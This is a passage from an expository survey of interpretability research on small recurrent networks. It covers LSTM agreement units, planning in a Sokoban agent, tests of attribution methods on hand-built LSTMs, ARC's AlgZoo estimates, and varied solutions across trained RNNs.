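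The cell value of one of these, unit 1150, rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped right after the verb, even when another verb came in between, as in a relative clause. The unit also had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, with positive weights to their forget gates and negative weights to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored. After the verb, the unit becomes negative and pushes the gates the other way.

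The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing the whole group of syntax units lowered accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun, but removing unit 1150 alone did not have an effect comparable to that of removing a number unit. Other units may be able to replace it. The evidence that it acts as a controller therefore comes mainly from its activity and weights. A more direct test would be to switch it off halfway through a sentence and check whether the number units then store the next noun.

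### Predicting a failure on new sentences

If only two units carry number over long distances, the network should have trouble with sentences that require it to remember two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, with sentences such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to remember the number of "boy" until "knows" and, in the meantime, the number of "farmer" until "watches". By the time it reads "farmer", the long-range units already hold the number of "boy", and the short-range units will switch to the number of "fathers". The network should therefore get "watches" wrong, but not "knows".

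They used an Italian LSTM of the same size, partly because it handled nested sentences better than the English one. To check first that it had a similar mechanism, they trained 19 more Italian networks with different random initial weights and removed units from all 20. Unlike in English, removing any one unit didn't bring accuracy down to chance. Removing the most important unit in the original Italian network lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Across the 20 networks, removing two units brought average accuracy on these sentences down to chance, and removing more brought it down to about 10%, so the damaged networks mostly predicted singular verbs, whatever the subject. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as in English. Some networks stored singular and plural as opposite signs in one unit, instead of using a unit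 for each.

The researchers then generated 4,096 sentences of each of four types. In the successive types, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the number unit can be reused. The table shows the predictions and results for the inner verb, in italics, when the two subjects differ in number:

| Type | Example, translated from Italian | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy *loves* | good | almost no errors |
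| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy *knows* | good | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy *observes* avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers *loves* avoids | poor | worse than chance |

The network did better than chance on the outer verb of both nested types, also as predicted. Recordings showed that the most important number unit held the outer subject's number until the outer verb. This explains why, in long nested sentences, the network usually gave the inner verb the outer subject's number and so did worse than chance on that verb.

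This result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the ablation results that suggested it. The researchers built their explanation to fit those earlier results, so it would have fitted them whether or not it was right, but the nested sentences could have proved it wrong. The nested sentences also distinguish it from an obvious alternative, that agreement gets harder as the distance between subject and verb grows. The alternative predicts more errors on the outer verb, which is always farther from its subject than the inner verb is, but the network made more errors on the inner verb.

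However, other mechanisms can fail in the same way. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four transformers on similar sentences. Transformers have no LSTM cells or gates, yet these also fell from near-perfect accuracy on the inner verb to worse than chance when three more words separated the inner subject from its verb. The failure alone therefore doesn't identify the LSTM's mechanism, and the ablations and recordings are still needed.

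It's also unclear how far the prediction extends to other LSTMs. In Marvin and Linzen's English tests, the LSTM made more errors on the outer verb of short nested sentences than on the inner one. Their scoring may account for some of this, but their LSTM may also have been worse at keeping the outer subject's number in memory while it read a clause.

Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 Italian speakers on the same four types of sentence, asking them to spot agreement errors. People also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they remained slightly better than chance on the long nested sentences, and the extra length did not significantly increase the effect of having one singular and one plural subject. A mechanism found in a network can therefore suggest useful experiments on people even if people don't use that mechanism.

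### Correcting the hidden state with a classifier

An experimenter can also change a feature that is spread over many units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with diagnostic classifiers in the English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later analysed.

They first trained classifiers to predict the verb's number from the hidden and cell states at different steps. On sentences where the LSTM later produced the wrong verb form, the classifiers were less accurate even at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared. This suggested that the LSTM sometimes stores the number badly from the start, and that correcting it at the subject might help.

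The correction works as follows. The experimenter stops the LSTM after the subject, uses the classifier to predict the verb's number, and computes the classifier's error $L$ from the correct answer. A small step then changes the hidden state $h$ and the cell state $c$ in the direction that reduces this error:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad c' = c - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}$$

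Giulianelli and colleagues chose a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 and applied the correction in both layers. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence normally. They tested this on Gulordava and colleagues' English sentences:

| Sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7% | 75.6% |

For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest", but with the correction it preferred "suggests". The change lasted until the verb and also affected the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

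The improvement on the original sentences is less certain than the percentages suggest, because it amounts to only three of 41 sentences. The improvement on the nonsense versions amounts to 18 of 369, but these share the structures of the same 41 originals. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to improve a language model. It is useful as evidence that the LSTM uses the information the classifier found. That evidence would be stronger if pushing the state towards the wrong grammatical number made the LSTM less accurate and a random push of the same size had little effect.

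The finding that errors begin at the subject seems to conflict with Lakretz and colleagues' observation that the long-range units are almost always right. Both could be true, because a classifier that reads the whole state may rely heavily on the short-range units. Giulianelli and colleagues found signs that the network stores number in two ways. Classifiers trained at the subject or at the verb worked poorly at other steps, while those trained on the steps in between worked well on one another's data.

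### Does the Sokoban agent plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player must push each box on a grid onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an RNN to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The network had no built-in method for predicting the results of its moves or searching through them. Their best version solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

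The network runs its three LSTM layers three times before each move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of hidden units for every square. When Guez and colleagues let the network process the first view of a level for extra steps before moving, it solved more levels. They took this as a sign of planning, since a system that plans should benefit from more computation before it acts. They called their approach behaviourist because it judged planning by what the agent does rather than how it works.

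Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. They set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. It did far better than the same kind of classifier trained on the board, so the network had already computed much of what the prediction required. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Changing the hidden state to represent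 a different plan could make the agent carry out that plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reached similar conclusions on harder levels with their own trained copy of the agent. Their intervention makes the smallest change to the hidden state that raises a classifier's score for a chosen direction to a level $\alpha$. If the classifier's weights are $p$, the new state is

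$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

They measured how often the agent's action changed accordingly. The best-case figures count a success if the agent could be moved in any of the alternative directions that did not obviously ruin the level. The F1 score combines how many of a classifier's positive predictions are correct with how many of the true cases it finds:

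| Feature | F1 of the classifier | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box is about as easy to decode as the agent's direction and much easier than the next target, but changing any of these three rarely changed the action. Only changing the planned box movements had a strong effect, and even then the agent often formed a better plan as soon as the intervention stopped. The researchers changed the state at only one square, so the state at the other squares may still have encoded the old plan.

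The 2024 study also explained why extra steps help. In this copy of the agent, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the decoded plan became longer and more accurate during these steps. On levels that the agent could solve only with extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles without touching a box. If the circling serves to improve the plan, extra steps at the start should make it unnecessary, and six extra steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

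Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the agent compares several plans and picks the best. They failed to decode a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense.

### Reading the plan without a classifier

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), that they could read the plan without a classifier. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one hidden unit for every square. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in one particular direction. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels.

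To test these labels, they used an ablation designed to avoid putting the network in unfamiliar states. They set a channel's previous value to zero but let the network recompute its current value from the board and the other channels. This removes the information the channel carries over from earlier moves while keeping its value closer to the normal range. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, and ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also ablated 37 random path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. The path channels are more important, though the others evidently contribute too.

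The study also corrected the earlier classifiers, which had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Changing the path channels for the agent's movement redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for changes based on the classifier. For box movements the difference was small, 86.3% compared with 82.5%, and the margins of error overlap.

Because the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could read from the weights how the network builds it. Some weights start a path next to each box and target. Others extend a path by one square in its current direction or, more weakly, around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path until it disappears and another route can replace it.

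The researchers also used this account to change the agent's weights successfully. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which helped it keep longer paths stable. They also found path-extending weights in four other trained networks.

The most important correction is that the network can hold competing plans at the same time before the agent chooses one, which the 2024 study had not found. On a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels at first. The channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

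Whether this counts as search depends on what it means to evaluate a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path's strength works partly like an estimate of its value, since targets raise the strength and obstacles lower it. But the strength doesn't reflect the path's length, even though every move reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target.

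## Trying the methods on small and hand-built networks

Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct their account of the Sokoban agent within about a year, and nobody can look up the agent's true algorithm to see whether the new account is complete. This problem affects every method described so far. If a method gives an odd result on a trained network, either the network is odd or the method is wrong. It therefore makes sense to try a method first on a network whose mechanism is known because someone set its weights by hand, or on a trained network small enough to check.

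### Importance scores on hand-built LSTMs

Many tools explain a single output by giving every input symbol an importance score, usually shown as a coloured highlight. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tested five ways of computing these scores on four LSTMs with hand-set weights.

The simplest of these LSTMs decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It has one cell, and all its gates stay almost exactly at 1. Each a adds 0.46 to the cell and each b subtracts 0.46. The score for "yes" is tanh of the cell value and the score for "no" is always about 0.2, so the LSTM answers "yes" whenever there is at least one more a than b. Each symbol enters as a vector, (1,0) for a and (0,1) for b. The five methods measure a symbol's importance for the "yes" score as follows:

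- Occlusion replaces the symbol's vector with zeros and measures how much the score falls.
- Saliency takes the derivative of the score with respect to each entry of the vector and adds the derivatives up.
- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its entry before adding.
- Integrated gradients does the same, but averages the derivatives along a path from an all-zero input to the real one.
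- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at every sum in proportion to what each term contributed.

Hao expected all symbols to get scores of about the same size, positive for a and negative for b. On the string aabbb, the cell ends at −0.46 and the "yes" score is −0.43. We can work out what each method gives:

| Method | Each a | First two b's | Last b |
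|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |

Saliency fails on every string. Raising the first entry of a vector increases the score as much as raising the second entry decreases it, so the two derivatives always cancel. LRP fails here because the cell is back at 0 after aabb, so the final −0.46 comes entirely from the last b and LRP passes nothing back to the earlier symbols. Hao confirmed this by moving the gate values further from 1, so that the cell no longer returned exactly to 0. With gates at 0.998, LRP gave zero scores to balanced beginnings like aabb in only 6.5% of the test strings, compared with 99.8% when the gates were closest to 1. The LSTM still classified 99.8% of the strings correctly.

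### Two LSTMs with the same answers

In a harder task, the LSTM has to detect whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with any number of symbols allowed between the two letters. Hao built two LSTMs that classify every string correctly. One uses seven counters. The other simulates a state machine and clears its cell at every step. At most one of its hidden units is active at a time, and that unit represents the machine's current state together with the latest symbol.

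The string aacb gets a "yes" because a b follows an a, and the c is irrelevant. On the state-machine LSTM, saliency, gradient × input and LRP all highlight only the final b, because the earlier symbols can affect the answer only through the input gate. That gate is so close to 0 or 1 that its derivatives vanish, and LRP doesn't pass scores through gates.

Occlusion goes wrong in another way. Replacing a symbol with zeros resets this LSTM's hidden state to its starting value, so the LSTM then judges only the symbols that come afterwards:

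| Symbol replaced | Symbols still judged | Answer | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a | acb | yes | zero |
| Second a | cb | no | not zero |
| c | b | no | not zero |
| b | none | no longer "yes" | not zero |

Occlusion therefore highlights the c and misses the first a. It ablates the input and, like ablating hidden units, can have unintended side effects.

Whether some of the failures count as failures depends on what importance means. On the counter LSTM, occlusion gives both a's in aacb a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the other. Hao counts this as an error, since each a forms a pair with the b. But zero is correct if the score is meant to show whether the output depends on that particular a.

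Hao also ran a test that doesn't require an expected highlight. It removes the symbol with the highest score, recomputes the scores, and repeats this until the correct answer changes to "no". The better the scores, the less of the string has to go. The best possible result was 42.7% of the string, and removing symbols at random took 96.1%:

| Method | Counter LSTM | State-machine LSTM |
|---|---|---|
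| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Integrated gradients is close to the best possible on one LSTM and close to random on the other. Someone with a trained network usually doesn't know which of the two it resembles, so they can't tell whether the method's scores are good. On the fourth LSTM, which uses a stack to predict closing brackets, all three derivative-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero.

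Hao's gates are more extreme than those of most trained networks, which probably makes the methods look worse than they would in practice. But trained networks can have the same problem, since Shibata and colleagues found that the forget gates of trained language models were mostly close to 0 or 1.

### A one-unit network that its author misread

Small trained networks don't have the artificial weights of hand-built ones, but they can still be hard to interpret. *Analyzing GRU Training Dynamics on the Adding Problem* (Simonetti, 2025) studies a GRU with one hidden unit and 17 parameters. The GRU reads a list of numbers, each with a flag of 0 or 1, and should output the sum of the flagged ones. Every training list had four numbers, two of them flagged. After examining the weights, Simonetti concluded that the GRU had learned to count to four and add two numbers.

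Simonetti then tried lists of one to eight numbers with one to four flags. Every training list had four numbers, two flagged and two unflagged, so only new lists could show which of these properties the GRU's accuracy depended on. The GRU did well only when exactly two numbers were unflagged. With three numbers and one flag, for example, 70% of its answers were within 10% of the correct sum.

One simple explanation is that each unflagged number shifts the hidden state by a roughly fixed amount, and the output layer corrects for two such shifts. That would not be counting in any useful sense. Recording the hidden state after one, two and three unflagged numbers would test this explanation.

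### The second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has looked for the size at which a complete explanation stops being feasible. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents a collection of RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are simple RNNs without the constant term and with tanh replaced by ReLU, which sets negative values to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inputs are $n$ random numbers from a normal distribution. After the last one, the network scores each position and answers with the highest-scoring one. A network with $d$ hidden units has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

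| Hidden units | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built network that is always right. If $u$ and $v$ are its two hidden units, the update is

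$$u' = \text{ReLU}(x - (u - v)), \qquad v' = \text{ReLU}((u - v) - x)$$

After the first number, $u - v$ equals $x_1$. After the second, $u$ is $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $v$ is $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The score for position 1 is $u - v = x_2 - x_1$ and the score for position 2 is $x_1 - x_2$, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the values don't match exactly. Let $\Delta$ be its score for position 2 minus its score for position 1, which should be positive when $x_1$ is larger. Because ReLU only switches units on and off, $\Delta$ is linear within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs:

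$$\Delta = a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$$

The coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both positive and vary from region to region. In four regions, only one unit is on at the end, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are far enough apart that $\Delta$ has the right sign even though $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ. In the other two regions, which contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, both units are on, and the network gets close cases right only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$.

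The network is therefore wrong only when the input falls in the thin gap between the line $x_1 = x_2$ and the slightly tilted line where $\Delta = 0$. The angle between them is about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-11}$ radians. There is one such gap on each side of the origin, and a random pair is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-11}}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

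This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. An experimenter can also use the explanation to find errors. A sample of 2,000 random pairs has an 86% chance of containing no error, but the pair 1 and 1.0002, tried in both orders, should produce one.

### Deducing the accuracy from the weights

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate because it deduces the accuracy from the network's structure instead of measuring it on examples. By ARC's practical standard, an explanation should yield an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling gives for the same amount of computation.

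Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation has to yield equally accurate estimates with the same amount of computation, and do so reliably, because a single estimate could be right by luck. ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many variants of the network, then averaging the squared error of the estimates over all of them.

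Testing a network on a sample of inputs assumes that unseen inputs behave like the sampled ones. In the usual definition, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes, a mechanistic estimate never assumes this about the network or any part of it. For example, Network B gets only one string of length 11 wrong. A random sample can easily miss that string, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%, but we can deduce from the weights that the accuracy is exactly 2,047 out of 2,048.

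ARC is interested in such estimates because of rare failures. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, when catastrophes are rare, drawing random inputs is an extremely slow way to estimate how often an AI system would act catastrophically. An estimate deduced from the weights would not depend on finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

ARC also has a stricter standard called surprise accounting. Each check in the explanation that could have come out differently adds bits to a total, one for each fifty-fifty possibility. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and their near-equality in the other two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select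 the network. Checking regions one by one meets this standard here, but it would fail on deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Where the explanation runs out

The 32-parameter network already has too many regions for ARC to accept a complete list of them as an explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries between the units to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling, though ARC is less sure that they reflect a full understanding of the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

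For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of units that receive little from the rest, and found that units 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Their approximate update is

$$h_2' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \text{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4)$$

An example shows how this works:

| Number read | $h_2$ | $h_4$ | $h_2 + h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
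| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous step, unit 4 holds any increase at the current step, and their sum is the maximum so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). Unit 7 subtracts the latest number from this maximum. Units 6 and 1 do something similar, but unit 6 leaves out the second most recent number and unit 1 leaves out the third most recent. Such maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

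ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 hidden units and the trained network has only 16, so the two can't work the same way unit for unit. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret. The formulas for the five interpreted units are also approximate, and the errors grow as the units get more complex. ARC can therefore describe part of the mechanism but cannot deduce the 95.3% from it. It has set this as a public challenge.

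### Two readers try the 432-parameter network

Replies to the post show that chosen inputs can reveal much more about the network. Martin Keane set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The two largest of ten random numbers are both positive about 99% of the time, so zeroing the others usually leaves the correct answer unchanged. The network can evidently compare two numbers and report the right position, and its errors come from interference by the other eight.

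The zeros also made the activity easier to follow. With only one or two non-zero inputs, most steps apply the recurrent weights to the existing state, and Keane could watch some groups of units oscillate. The set of active units was quite stable after a large input. Once we know which units are active, we can treat ReLU as setting the others to zero, so many steps combine into a single matrix. Keane found that this matrix behaves differently depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first.

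However, these inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and they remove the interference that causes the errors. An account based on them could explain why the network usually works without predicting how often it fails. Keane wasn't sure that the analysis met ARC's brief.

Another reader described what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state with the formula

$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0)$$

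Here $M$ and $S$ are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. The formula had an $R^2$ of 0.992, although this fell to about 0.95 for some subsets.

The reader fitted $a$ and $b$ to recorded activity and did not derive them from the weights. ARC's analysis predicts a formula of this type for three of the four units, but no similar prediction is available for unit 8. Unit 6, for instance, receives the value of unit 2, which is the maximum before the latest number. If the latest number is the largest so far, that value is the second-largest, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Otherwise $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

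Even a very high $R^2$ doesn't determine the accuracy. The network is wrong on only 4.7% of sequences, and many of these are probably close calls that depend on small differences in the hidden state. A formula that leaves 0.8% of the variance unexplained could miss those differences.

### Weaker standards

ARC argues that since large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large one. This is reasonable if the goal is a complete explanation, but many people want only a partial one. The explanations of Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM and of the Sokoban agent were both useful without an estimate of accuracy.

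ARC's standard also doesn't require human understanding. An algorithm could meet it by tracking thousands of quantities that mean nothing to a reader, and ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. Conversely, someone could know a network's algorithm well and still be unable to add up the effects of many small imperfections in its weights.

An explanation can also be judged by whether someone could rebuild the network from it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI models wrote the weights of transformers directly for 17 tasks, and the researchers had each network rebuilt from a description of at most 200 words. On the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for a control. All of these networks solved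 the tasks perfectly, so comparing their outputs could not have shown that the descriptions helped.

### Progress since the challenge

ARC has not announced a solution for the 432-parameter network in its later posts. Its progress has been on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of feed-forward networks without running any inputs through them. Their method starts from the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes the distribution's averages, its correlations and some finer features of its shape. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 10 to 100.

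The method works better on wider networks and worse on deeper ones. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed setting did worse than sampling. The AlgZoo network is hard on both counts because it has only 16 units and applies them ten times in a row. It is also trained, so its weights have structure that a method for random weights does not use. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. ARC's prize contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), offers at least $100,000 for better estimates, but it also uses random networks.

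According to the ARC researcher's overview, the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

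## When networks that behave alike compute differently

An explanation of one trained network may not fit another trained on the same task. Training starts from random weights, so two runs can produce networks that give the same answers in different ways. Jarne and Laje reported this for small RNNs trained on timing and logic tasks in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (2019). Later studies have trained hundreds of networks per task to find out how much they vary.

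Two hidden units are enough for an example. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 networks whose hidden state $x$ starts at (1,0), receives no input and changes continuously:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W\tanh(x)$$

The only requirement was that $x$ be at (0,1) at time 10. Some networks came to rest near the target. Others passed it while moving round a closed loop (a limit cycle), and others passed through it and then decayed towards zero. These networks look the same at time 10, but running them for longer reveals the differences.

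### Reproducing an interval

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 simple RNNs, with 20 to 50 hidden units, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In the interval-reproduction task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and later a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. The training intervals ranged from 20 to 50 steps.

Two of these networks performed well on the training intervals but had different internal activity. In one, the hidden state followed the same path after Ready as it did after Set. In effect, the network counted down from the longest training interval, and the Set pulse moved it to a different point in the same countdown. In the other, the hidden state followed an almost circular path after Ready, and Set sent it to a separate region.

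A simplified version of each shows why longer intervals separate them. Suppose the first network sets a counter to 50 at Ready, lowers it by one at each step, and produces Go when it reaches 0. At Set, it replaces the counter's value $c$ with $50 - c$. After an interval of 30 steps the counter is at 20, so Set changes it to 30, and Go follows 30 steps later. Suppose the second network moves round a circle once every 60 steps, and its position at Set determines the delay before Go. Intervals of 30 and 90 steps then leave it at the same position:

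| Interval | Correct time of Go | Countdown | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 steps after Set | 30 steps after Set | 30 steps after Set |
| 45 | 45 steps after Set | 45 steps after Set | 45 steps after Set |
| 90 | 90 steps after Set | 50 steps after Ready, before Set | 30 steps after Set |

The trained networks were less tidy, but Turner and colleagues found the same two signs. On long intervals, the countdown network produced Go at a fixed time after Ready, before Set had arrived. The other network's responses showed that its circular path had become a limit cycle.

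A second task, delayed discrimination, gave a similar result. The network had to store the size of one pulse until another arrived, then indicate which was larger. One network stored the size as a nearly motionless hidden state, and another stored it as an oscillation. Although the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle, the oscillation showed in the output only when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

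To compare all 400 networks on a task, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph by merging hidden states that have the same output and the same past and future under the task's inputs, much as state machine extraction does. The graph's arrows show what happens when a pulse arrives or when time passes without one. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks on interval reproduction, and four accounted for 88% on the third task, judging which of two intervals was longer. The networks varied more on delayed discrimination, where eight graphs accounted for only 69%.

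The type of network also affected which graphs appeared. Some graphs appeared in simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs alike, but the most common graph among GRUs on interval reproduction was rare or absent among simple RNNs.

### Which differences longer inputs reveal

An extrapolation test can reveal a difference between two networks only if that difference changes the output on some input the experimenter can supply. Network A and its copy with the units swapped will get the same result on every such test.

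A test can also reveal a difference unrelated to how the networks perform the trained task. The two most common types on interval reproduction behaved similarly throughout the training intervals and differed only after Go. When Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each network's type from its activity on training inputs, it did better than chance overall but confused these two. Saying that they reproduce intervals in different ways would be misleading. The countdown and oscillating networks are a better example of networks that perform the same task differently, because their recorded activity also differs on the training inputs.

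A wrong answer on a long input doesn't identify its cause either. A network that produces Go too early after a 90-step interval might have an oscillation, or its memory of the interval might have decayed. Testing many intervals would help, because an oscillation would make the same delays recur as the intervals get longer. In the task of comparing two intervals, however, Turner and colleagues found it less clear how the networks' activity related to their responses outside the training range.

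### The same fixed points in different networks

Two years earlier, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks per task, covering four recurrent designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random starts for each combination. Much of their analysis concerns fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it.

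Fixed points are a natural way to store bits. One hidden unit can store one bit with the update

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 or −1 when a pulse arrives and 0 otherwise. Without a pulse, there are stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. If the unit is at 0.96 and a pulse of −1 arrives, it moves to $\tanh(1.92 - 3) \approx -0.79$ and then settles at −0.96. It stays there until the next positive pulse.

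Three such units can store three bits. Each can be at any of its three fixed points, so the network has 27. The eight stable ones form the corners of a cube. The other 19 are unstable, with 12 on the cube's edges, six on its faces and one at its centre.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained their networks on this three-bit memory task. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and unstable ones that directed the hidden state from one stable point to another. The researchers started each network many times near each fixed point, recorded where it went, and turned the results into a graph. These graphs were very similar across all the designs.

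The shape of the activity varied much more. The researchers measured how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. On this measure, the networks clustered by design and activation function. A trained network could resemble an untrained network of the same design more than a trained network of another design. High similarity between two networks' activity is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

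The agreement between graphs also has a limit, because the researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the total, so the result describes the large majority of solutions, but they were the networks most likely to have worked differently.

### How both results can hold

The two studies used different tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' dynamics under the inputs of the trained task, while Turner and colleagues went outside the training range. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that the timing of the required output matters. The memory task requires the right output at every step, and the timing of the next pulse is unpredictable. A hidden state that drifts is likely to cause an error eventually, so a stable fixed point is an obvious solution. Interval reproduction requires only one pulse at the end of the trial,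 so the network is much freer in what it does before then.

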